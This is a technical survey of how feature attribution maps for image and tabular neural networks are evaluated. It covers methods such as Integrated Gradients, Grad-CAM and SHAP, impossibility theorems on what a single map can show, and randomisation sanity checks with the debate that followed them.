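# Evaluating Feature Attribution Maps for Neural Networks, and Whether a Single Map Can Be Judged Alone

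## Attribution maps and what can be judged about them

A feature attribution map scores each part of a neural network's input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to the network's output. For images, the scores usually appear as a coloured layer over the picture, which is why people also call these maps saliency maps or heatmaps. Developers use them to look for faults in a model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also suggest that a network that predicts a condition from a scan could show doctors which part of the scan led to the prediction.

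The best-known attribution methods, the procedures that produce such maps, date from 2013 to 2017. Their inventors tested them on image classifiers that are long outdated, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, but the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still covers all seven methods described below.

### From image to scores to map

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. It returns one number per class, called the class score or logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually converts the scores to values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and people read these as probabilities. In Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, for example, the 1,000-class classifier VGG-16 labels a photograph of a dog "greyhound" with a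 probability of 35%, a bowl of ramen "soup bowl" with 50%, and an octopus "eel" with 70%.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define an attribution method as a function of a model, an input and a class. The function's output, the map, has one number per input feature. A photograph therefore has 1,000 maps for one method and one network with 1,000 classes, and 999 of them are for classes the network did not choose. It also matters whether a map is for the class's raw score or its softmax probability. A probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using raw scores.

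### Seven methods

In the formulas, x is the input, xᵢ is its i-th feature and S is the score for the class in question.

The gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to image classifiers, is the simplest method:

∂S/∂xᵢ

The gradient for feature i measures how fast the class score changes when that feature changes very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign, and for colour images they kept the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel.

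Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that this is a linear estimate of how much the score would change if the feature were set to zero.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, needs an explicit baseline input x′, which stands for "feature absent" and for images is often a black picture:

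(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method gradually changes the baseline into the image and integrates the gradient along the way. The resulting attributions sum exactly to S(x) − S(x′), the difference between the network's scores for the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the last convolutional layer, the last stage at which such a network still keeps track of where things are in the picture. That layer holds a stack of grids A¹, A², and so on, each of which responds to some visual pattern:

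αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all cells of grid k

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it raises the class score, adds the weighted grids together, and sets negative values in the sum to zero. For VGG-16, the result is a coarse 14 × 14 grid, which the software stretches to the size of the photograph.

Guided backpropagation is defined by a procedure rather than a formula. These networks contain many rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. To compute a gradient, the software sends a signal back from the output through these units and blocks it at every unit whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. This produces cleaner maps, but they can miss features that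 count against the class, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje observed in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered one portion of the image at a time, with a grey square, and watched the classifier's output:

S(x) − S(x with patch p covered)

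The score of a patch is simply how far the class score falls when the patch disappears.

SHAP comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over Shapley's rule for dividing a joint payoff among players:

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out i, and v(T) is the expected output when only the features in T are known. The formula gives the average change in expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels and therefore 10,000! orders, so practical versions of SHAP approximate this average.

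### One function and two sets of scores

Shrikumar and colleagues used a very small network to show how far these methods can part ways. It computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the sum of the two features until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. Engineers call this saturation. The output is 0 at the baseline input (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1).

| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) | The question behind the scores |
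|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | Does a tiny change in this feature move the output? |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | The same, scaled by the feature's value |
| Occlusion of one feature | 0 and 0 | Does the output fall if this feature alone goes to 0? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | What share of the rise from the baseline falls to this feature, if both grow together? |
| Shapley values, with 0 for "absent" | 0.5 and 0.5 | What does this feature add on average, if the features arrive one by one? |

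The function is flat at (1, 1), so both gradients are zero. Removing either feature also gives zero, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) both equal 1, the same as f(1, 1). Integrated Gradients follows the path (α, α) from the baseline. The slope for each feature is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each feature gets 0.5. For the Shapley values, the first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders also gives each feature 0.5.

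No row contains a mistake, but a viewer can still misread any of them. The zeros do not mean that the network ignored both features, because removing both drops the output from 1 to 0. Nor does 0.5 mean that losing one feature would halve the output. The 0.5 values also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the output is already 1, Integrated Gradients also gives zero to both features.

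Even partial saturation can make the gradient small where the input has had a large effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

The two methods that agree in the table, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, give the example of a function that takes the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

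So there is no agreed true map to compare a given map against, a difficulty that Gevaert and colleagues treat as central to evaluation. To test how well Grad-CAM reflected the network, Selvaraju and colleagues therefore had to use another method, occlusion, as the reference. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method. That may be right, but occlusion gives zero to both features in the table, so the result applies only to the effect of removing a single patch.

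Some maps are still worse than others. If a feature cannot affect the output at all, the answer to every question in the table is zero, so a map that gives the feature a high score is wrong on all of them.

### Four judgements

People who look at a map tend to run together four judgements:

- Whether the method is good. This depends on how its maps behave over many inputs and models, and one map cannot settle it.
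- Whether this map is faithful, that is, whether it reflects what the model in fact relied on for this input.
- Whether this prediction is correct, that is, whether the output matches the true label.
- Whether the model is sound, that is, whether it relies on features that hold up on new data. An unsound model relies on spurious features, such as a watermark that happens to go with one class in the training pictures.

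A person looking at a map can judge only its plausibility, meaning how sensible it looks to them. Sarpong and Commey credit Jacovi and Goldberg with separating plausibility from faithfulness, and warn that scoring maps against human annotations mixes the two.

*Saliency Maps* includes a map of an octopus that VGG-16 classified as an eel. The map was made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and it highlights mostly the animal. It looks sensible even though the prediction is wrong, and it may well be faithful, since a network that mistook an octopus's arms for an eel would have relied on those pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly found that when they viewed photographs VGG-16 had misclassified alongside the maps for the predicted classes, the mistakes looked reasonable. Such maps can help a developer understand an error, but someone who tries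 to catch errors by looking for odd maps would miss errors like these.

Conversely, a map can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "boat" because of the water, but the map neatly outlines the hull. Such a map can even be made without the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a plain edge detector produces pictures strikingly similar to those of some attribution methods.

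An implausible map is no easier to interpret than a plausible one. VGG-16 classified the greyhound correctly, but the Grad-CAM map in *Saliency Maps* highlights only a book beside the dog. The network may have relied on the book, or Grad-CAM may have produced a wrong map. Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned from experiments to mathematical requirements because errors of the model and errors of the method are hard to tell apart. A highlighted background is not always a sign of error, either. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf, which can be legitimate evidence for a butterfly.

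The soundness of a model is a separate question, because an unsound model can be right most of the time. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images per class from a search engine. The model scored 82% on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network was using faces and hairstyles, and a count of the training images supported this, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, the score rose to 90%. The maps led them to suspect a bias, which they then confirmed with the count and the retraining. A single correct prediction with its map centred on a face would have looked ordinary.

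A map can be clear even when the network gives the class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still picked out the right animals. They count this as robustness, but it also means that nobody could tell from those maps that the probabilities of both classes were close to zero.

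### What rescaling hides

Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so that the map's largest value gets the brightest colour. If three pixels have the scores 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 in one map, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in another, dividing each map by its maximum gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for both. The two pictures are then identical, although every score in the second map is a hundred times larger.

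The brightest spot therefore marks the highest score in that map but doesn't show whether the score is high compared with those in other maps. In a saturated network, where all the gradients are close to zero, rescaling turns the tiny remaining values into a vivid pattern. It also hides the one thing that completeness guarantees, which is that the scores add up to a meaningful total. Adebayo and colleagues, who rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1, note that viewers usually cannot see this property in Integrated Gradients maps. They argue that this doesn't affect how people perceive the maps, which is probably true and also explains why the loss goes unnoticed.

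Attribution maps often also leave out whether a value was positive or negative. Grad-CAM removes negative values by design, and many gradient maps show absolute values, which makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report all such steps, including clipping, smoothing and thresholds, along with the map.

### What to compare a map with

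Since the brightness of a map means little by itself, much depends on what a viewer can set beside it:

- Maps for other classes of the same image. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" light up different animals, while guided backpropagation's two maps are nearly identical. A map that stays the same whatever the class cannot explain why one class beat another.
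- Maps for other inputs to the same model. A bright corner in one picture may be chance, but a bright corner in every picture of a class suggests a watermark. A reference set is a collection of this kind from examples with known outcomes.
- Maps of the same image from other models, whether a rival network or a copy of the same network with random weights.
- Maps by other methods. Sarpong and Commey caution that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share such choices as the baseline and the meaning of "absent". Otherwise it reflects those choices, as in the two-feature example.
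- Control maps, which nobody needs the model to make: the output of an edge detector, a random pattern or a blank. If viewers do as well with a control map as with the real one, the real one has told them nothing about the model.

Most of these comparisons test whether a map depends on what it should. Only the reference set adds information about which predictions were correct.

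## What mathematics says a single map can establish

Software computes an attribution map from the model, the input and the class it is asked to explain, without using the true label. Suppose a network labels a spot on a scan "tumour", and only a biopsy can settle whether it is a tumour or a harmless cyst. The map for "tumour" will be the same whatever the biopsy shows. Concluding from the map that the prediction is correct therefore requires outside knowledge, either the viewer's own or from labelled examples.

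### The missing label

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize this argument in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They distinguish the rule that assigns true labels, the model, and the model's errors, which are the inputs where the model disagrees with the rule. In their framework, explanations come from the model alone. They conclude that without "task-specific human intuitions", an explanation may help people predict what the model will do but cannot help them find the true label or notice an error.

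The result assumes that the model contains no information that could improve on its own prediction, which may not be true of a real network. For instance, its maps might be more scattered when it is wrong. But discovering this pattern would require cases with known labels, so outside knowledge is still needed.

People can often see the true label in the image without the map. Anyone who looks at the octopus that VGG-16 called an eel can see the mistake because they know what an octopus looks like.

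The reply is stronger when the map points to something the viewer had overlooked. A radiologist may notice a faint shadow only because the map highlights it, and then change the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues allow for this, since in their account an explanation can activate knowledge a person already has. For prostate scans, that knowledge includes where the prostate lies and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. Someone without it could look at the same highlighted shadow and learn nothing about whether it was cancer. The map is least useful where people can't read the answer from the input at all, as when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

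Such knowledge can also mislead. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants agreed with a prediction more often when the explanation matched their intuitions, and intuitions can be wrong.

The soundness of a model raises a similar problem. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguish what a model predicts from how it reaches that prediction. In their example, a car classifier might use the body of the car or the highway behind it. A faithful map could reveal that the model used the highway, but the viewer would have to know from other sources that highways are poor evidence for cars.

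The map's remaining, narrower purpose is to show how the model treats this input. The label doesn't matter for that purpose, and one might expect a single map to be enough.

### Two models with the same score

Consider a model with one feature, t. The baseline input is 0 and the actual input is 1. Here are two possible models:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 2t up to t = 0.75, and 3 − 2t after that

The first rises steadily. The second rises twice as fast to a peak of 1.5 and then falls.

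| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients score | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at t = 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Output at t = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Output at t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at t = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

For g, Integrated Gradients adds up a slope of 2 over three quarters of the path and a slope of −2 over the last quarter, which gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Any method with the completeness property must give the same answer, because g has only one feature and that feature has to receive the whole difference in output.

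A user who wants a higher output should raise the feature t if the model is f and lower it if the model is g. The score of 1 doesn't show which change to make, but the plain gradient does, at least for small steps. However, lowering t all the way to 0.4 reduces g's output to 0.8, which is below its starting value.

Conversely, two functions that are identical near the input can get different scores. Let h(t) = 0.75 up to t = 0.75 and h(t) = t from there on. Near the input, h equals f, but h gets a score of 0.25 and f gets 1, because the score depends on what the model does at a baseline far from the input.

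### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the property already met in Integrated Gradients, except that a method may also use many baselines, as SHAP does, and subtract their average output.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model.

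SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a statistical test. A user wants to know which of two behaviours, b₀ or b₁, the model shows when feature j moves a little way from its present value. For instance, b₀ might be "the output rises" and b₁ "the output falls". The user looks at the map and applies some rule R, which gives the probability of answering b₁. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

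specificity = the lowest value of 1 − R(map) over all models that behave like b₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of R(map) over all models that behave like b₁

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. In the theorem, random guessing means ignoring the map and answering b₁ with probability p, which gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so the two always add up to 1.

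The theorem takes any input x, any feature j, any distance δ > 0, any distribution of baselines, and any two behaviours b₀ and b₁ on the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. It makes two assumptions:

1. Feature j can take every value in some larger interval around this one, and the baselines have a positive probability of falling in the larger interval but outside the smaller one.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain the functions that follow the chosen behaviour inside the small interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

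Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule R:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof builds two models that differ in the way the user cares about but have the same map. The first model follows b₀ near the input and depends on feature j alone. Linearity reduces the score of feature j to that of a one-feature model, and completeness fixes that score as the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Changing the model's slope further from the input changes this average without affecting the model's behaviour near the input, so the score can take any value, including zero. The second model is built the same way but follows b₁ near the input. With both slopes chosen to make the scores zero, both maps are zero everywhere, so the rule R must return the same probability p for both models. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

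This rules out some common readings of a map. A positive score doesn't in general mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

### From the worst case to trained networks

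The theorem is about the worst case. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over every model in the class, so a single pair of models can make a rule fail. A network trained on real data might never resemble either model. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary statistical tests also have to hold for every case their hypotheses allow, and that there are infinitely many such pairs for any two behaviours. I think the second point only partly answers this objection, because infinitely many models can fit that description and still be rare among trained networks.

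They also considered models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that, for certain baselines, the sign of the score at x = 1 differs from the sign of the true slope more than a quarter of the time.

They tested the question more directly in experiments on five small tables of data (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten small networks from different random starts and computed maps for 20 test examples. To measure how a network responded to a feature, they varied that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked if the maps' scores could predict whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to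 the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, three simpler methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On the images, all five methods were close to guessing.

The results for tabular data are strong evidence that the theorem describes more than rare exceptions. The image results are harder to interpret because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature. People read heatmaps by region, and a map could be useless for single pixels but still highlight the right region. The networks were also small, even for 2022.

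### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a blunt alternative: change the feature many times and see what the model does. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. If the user tries n random values, the chance of catching a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

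and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries already give 92%.

The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features can act together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same figures, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. That may be practical for one watermark, but the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The user must also decide in advance which pixels to test and what size of effect matters, whereas a map seems to provide an answer without either decision.

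### Equally good models that disagree

Even a map that describes its own model perfectly may say little about the data. Many datasets contain collinear features, which rise and fall together, and a model can rely on either one and do equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

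- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking does too. This takes the scores as given and doesn't ask whether they reflect what the model relied on.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a collinear group, some model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. The proof is short. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for every model, including the one that scores the other feature higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

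If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model swaps their scores but leaves its expected error unchanged. If the scores differ, the result is two equally good models that rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues also argue that ordinary random training will produce models with each ranking. They describe one step of that argument, that the two scores are almost never exactly equal, as informal.

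The proofs were checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The formalization contains 305 theorems and lemmas. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, while some of the numerical results need up to 16 further axioms, including simplified assumptions about how boosted decision trees choose features. Lean also exposed two contradictions in an early version of these axioms. It can't check whether the features in a particular dataset have the Rashomon property, which has to be measured.

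In a standard breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei correlate at 0.98. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on the dataset and ranked the features by their average SHAP scores. The order of perimeter and area flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Among 20 small neural networks, the rate was 40%. When the researchers recomputed the scores 20 times for one fixed network, the order never changed, so the flips came from differences between the networks, not from noise in SHAP.

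Correlation alone does not make a pair of features unstable. Another pair in the same dataset had a correlation of 0.82, but its ranking flipped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. In a set of real loans, no correlated pair was unstable.

These rankings average over many inputs. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single inputs are at least as unstable on average, provided the randomness in training is roughly independent of the variation between inputs. They have little evidence on images, but in 64-pixel pictures of the digits 0 and 1, 572 of the 2,016 pixel pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the models.

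A single map's finding that perimeter mattered more than area can therefore be true of one network and false of another that is equally accurate. This may not matter to someone checking the deployed network, but it should matter to someone who wants to learn about cancer. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. The average describes the models as a group and may not fit the one in use.

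### Which rule the model follows

A map can also fail to show how features work together. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The table lists the scores for three logical rules and for a model that ignores its input. XOR means that exactly one of the two features is 1.

| Rule | Shapley values | Occlusion of one feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
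| OR | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| XOR | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 |
| Constant output | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Shapley values can't distinguish AND, where both features are needed, from OR, where either is enough, and they give XOR the same attributions as a model that uses neither feature. Occlusion distinguishes AND from OR but gives OR the same attributions as a constant function.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) looked for such failures in trained networks. They built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR rules, added irrelevant inputs, and trained small convolutional networks and transformers. They applied 14 attribution methods to the networks that reached 100% accuracy. Because the rules were known, they could work out the smallest set of inputs that determined each answer. A map failed if any input in that set scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

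No method passed consistently. Integrated Gradients did best on this measure and still failed on 26% of examples, averaged over the two classes. KernelSHAP, a practical approximation of SHAP, failed on 45%, and Grad-CAM failed on 46%. If anything, these rates understate the failures, since Schwenke and Atzmueller handled negative scores in whichever way suited each method best. XOR was hard for all the methods. Schwenke and Atzmueller attribute this to the format, because one score per input cannot represent interactions, and they recommend scoring pairs of inputs as well.

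They acknowledge that their test can fail a map that is faithful to the network. A network can give the right answer every time even though irrelevant inputs slightly change its numerical output, and a map that highlights such an input would fail the test. The failure rates therefore combine errors in the maps with real effects of irrelevant inputs on the models. The table above doesn't have this problem, because its rules are exact.

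### What the theorems leave open

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it behaves the same way near the input as it does between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients gives feature j the score wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), where xⱼ is the feature's input value and x′ⱼ is its baseline value. Anyone who knows both values can recover the weight wⱼ from the score, as long as the values differ.

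A plain gradient map can also show whether a model is sensitive to very small changes in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this test is perfectly accurate if the change is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model, and the gradient doesn't show the threshold.

A nearby baseline helps for the same reason. In the example with f and g, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.9 changes the Integrated Gradients scores to 0.1 and −0.2, which correctly separates the two models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's first assumption fails when the only baseline lies inside the neighbourhood.

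Other assumptions about the model or the data might also help, but limiting how steep the model can be is not enough. Bilodeau and colleagues show that their result still holds under that limit. For collinear features, it helps to know that one has a much stronger effect than the other.

One inference from a single map needs no such assumptions. If a feature never affects the output, Integrated Gradients gives it a score of exactly zero. A score too far from zero to be numerical error therefore proves that the feature affects the output somewhere on the path from the baseline to the input. For example, such a score on a watermark shows that the network's output can depend on the watermark.

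This doesn't hold for every method. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x) is always zero, but guided backpropagation gives x a score of 1 whenever x is positive, because it blocks the negative signal that would have cancelled the positive one. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite work showing that one version of SHAP, which fills in missing features from the ones that are present, can give high scores to features the model never uses. Even with Integrated Gradients, the proof shows only that the watermark affects the output somewhere, so it may have made no difference to the predicted class.

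## Tests that change the model or input and check whether the map changes

The function max(0, x) − max(0, x) proves that guided backpropagation can assign importance to a feature the model never uses, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks. A direct way to find out is to destroy what a network has learned, make the map again and compare the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in 2018, and researchers have argued about them ever since. In other tests, the experimenter changes something that doesn't affect the output, and the map should stay the same.

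### Scrambling the weights

Training sets a network's weights, so replacing them with random numbers erases what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways:

- **Cascading randomization** starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, and each scrambled layer stays scrambled. By the last step, nothing is left of the training.
- **Layer-by-layer randomization** scrambles one layer and leaves all the others as trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

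Their main network was Inception v3, then a widely used classifier, trained on the photographs of ImageNet and scrambled in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). At each step they compared the new map with the original by eye and with four measures:

- the rank correlation of the scores, with their signs
- the rank correlation after dropping the signs
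- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarize the edges in each small cell of a picture

To check the measures themselves, they compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four came out within 0.005 of zero.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps didn't change, however much of the network was random. In the clearest example, an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones, the guided backpropagation map from a trained network is virtually indistinguishable from the map from a network with completely random weights. A doctor therefore can't use the trained network's map to find out anything about what the network learned.

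Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. That result deserves some caution because a conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked pixel for pixel like the guided backpropagation maps, which should not happen.

### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until its answers matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Since the labels no longer related to the pictures, the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

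| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the digit still stands out |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, the picture stays recognizable | Signs change, the picture stays recognizable |

A map that stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled labels is weaker evidence against a method than one that stays the same when the weights are randomized. Another reviewer pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorize that image, in which case the maps for true and shuffled labels should be similar. The reviewer still expected some difference, which seems reasonable.

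### The right picture with the wrong signs

Adebayo and three co-authors first reported the result for Integrated Gradients in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which concluded that trained and random networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the method's inventors, disputed the result. They attributed the similarity to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels whose score is zero by design.

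For example, a model might output a weighted sum of six pixels. With a black baseline, each pixel's Integrated Gradients score is its weight times its brightness. The trained weights are all 1, and scrambling changes the third and sixth to −1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Score, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
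| Score, scrambled | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Scrambled, sign dropped | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The two maps are identical if signs are ignored, so their rank correlation is 1, but with signs it is −0.06. The scores add up to 2.5 before scrambling and 0.1 after, as completeness requires. Rescaling the maps for display would hide this difference too.

Real digits behave much the same way. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and every black pixel scores zero whatever the network. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of unrelated positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their positions. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between trained and scrambled maps fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. It didn't fall further because both maps are still multiplied by the brightness of the image.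 Multiplying the same image by two different sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation went to zero.

Adebayo and colleagues report the same drop for signed scores in their full paper, so the two sides largely agree on the numbers but differ over what matters. Integrated Gradients scores depend on the weights, but a viewer who sees the usual picture, with signs dropped and values rescaled, could easily mistake a map from a random network for one from a trained network. Sundararajan and Taly accept that the display needs more work. They say they have not shown that the method is trustworthy, only that this experiment does not show it to be untrustworthy.

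### What the edge detector adds

Adebayo and colleagues also used the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, as a control map. Guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods that failed the weight test, produce the maps that most resemble this control.

They traced part of the resemblance to the way convolutional networks work. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter that slides over the picture, followed by ReLUs and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, which changes the gradient and makes the edge show up in the map even if the filter is random.

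One reviewer objected that a one-layer convolutional network is something like an edge detector, so a map full of edges may describe it correctly. Another said that networks do process edges and that the resemblance is no surprise. These are fair objections to treating the resemblance alone as evidence against a map, because a faithful map of a network that relies on outlines would also look like an outline drawing. But an edge detector can draw a neat outline around the right object without using the network, so such an outline is no evidence that a map depends on the network.

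### Why some maps barely change

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same failure in six more methods that alter the signal as it passes back through the network. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer according to their contributions. Only DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, passed.

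Sixt and colleagues explain that many of these methods multiply a long chain of matrices with no negative entries, which leaves the relative sizes of the final scores almost independent of the starting scores. Suppose each layer has two units, and going back through a layer turns the scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + b). One class starts with the scores (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After four layers, the scores are (34, 21) and (21, 13). Rescaled so that the larger is 1, they become (1, 0.618) and (1, 0.619). The two classes have practically the same map, and scrambling the top layer, which only changes the starting scores, would make no visible difference. Negative entries would prevent this, and Sixt and colleagues suggest that future methods should keep them.

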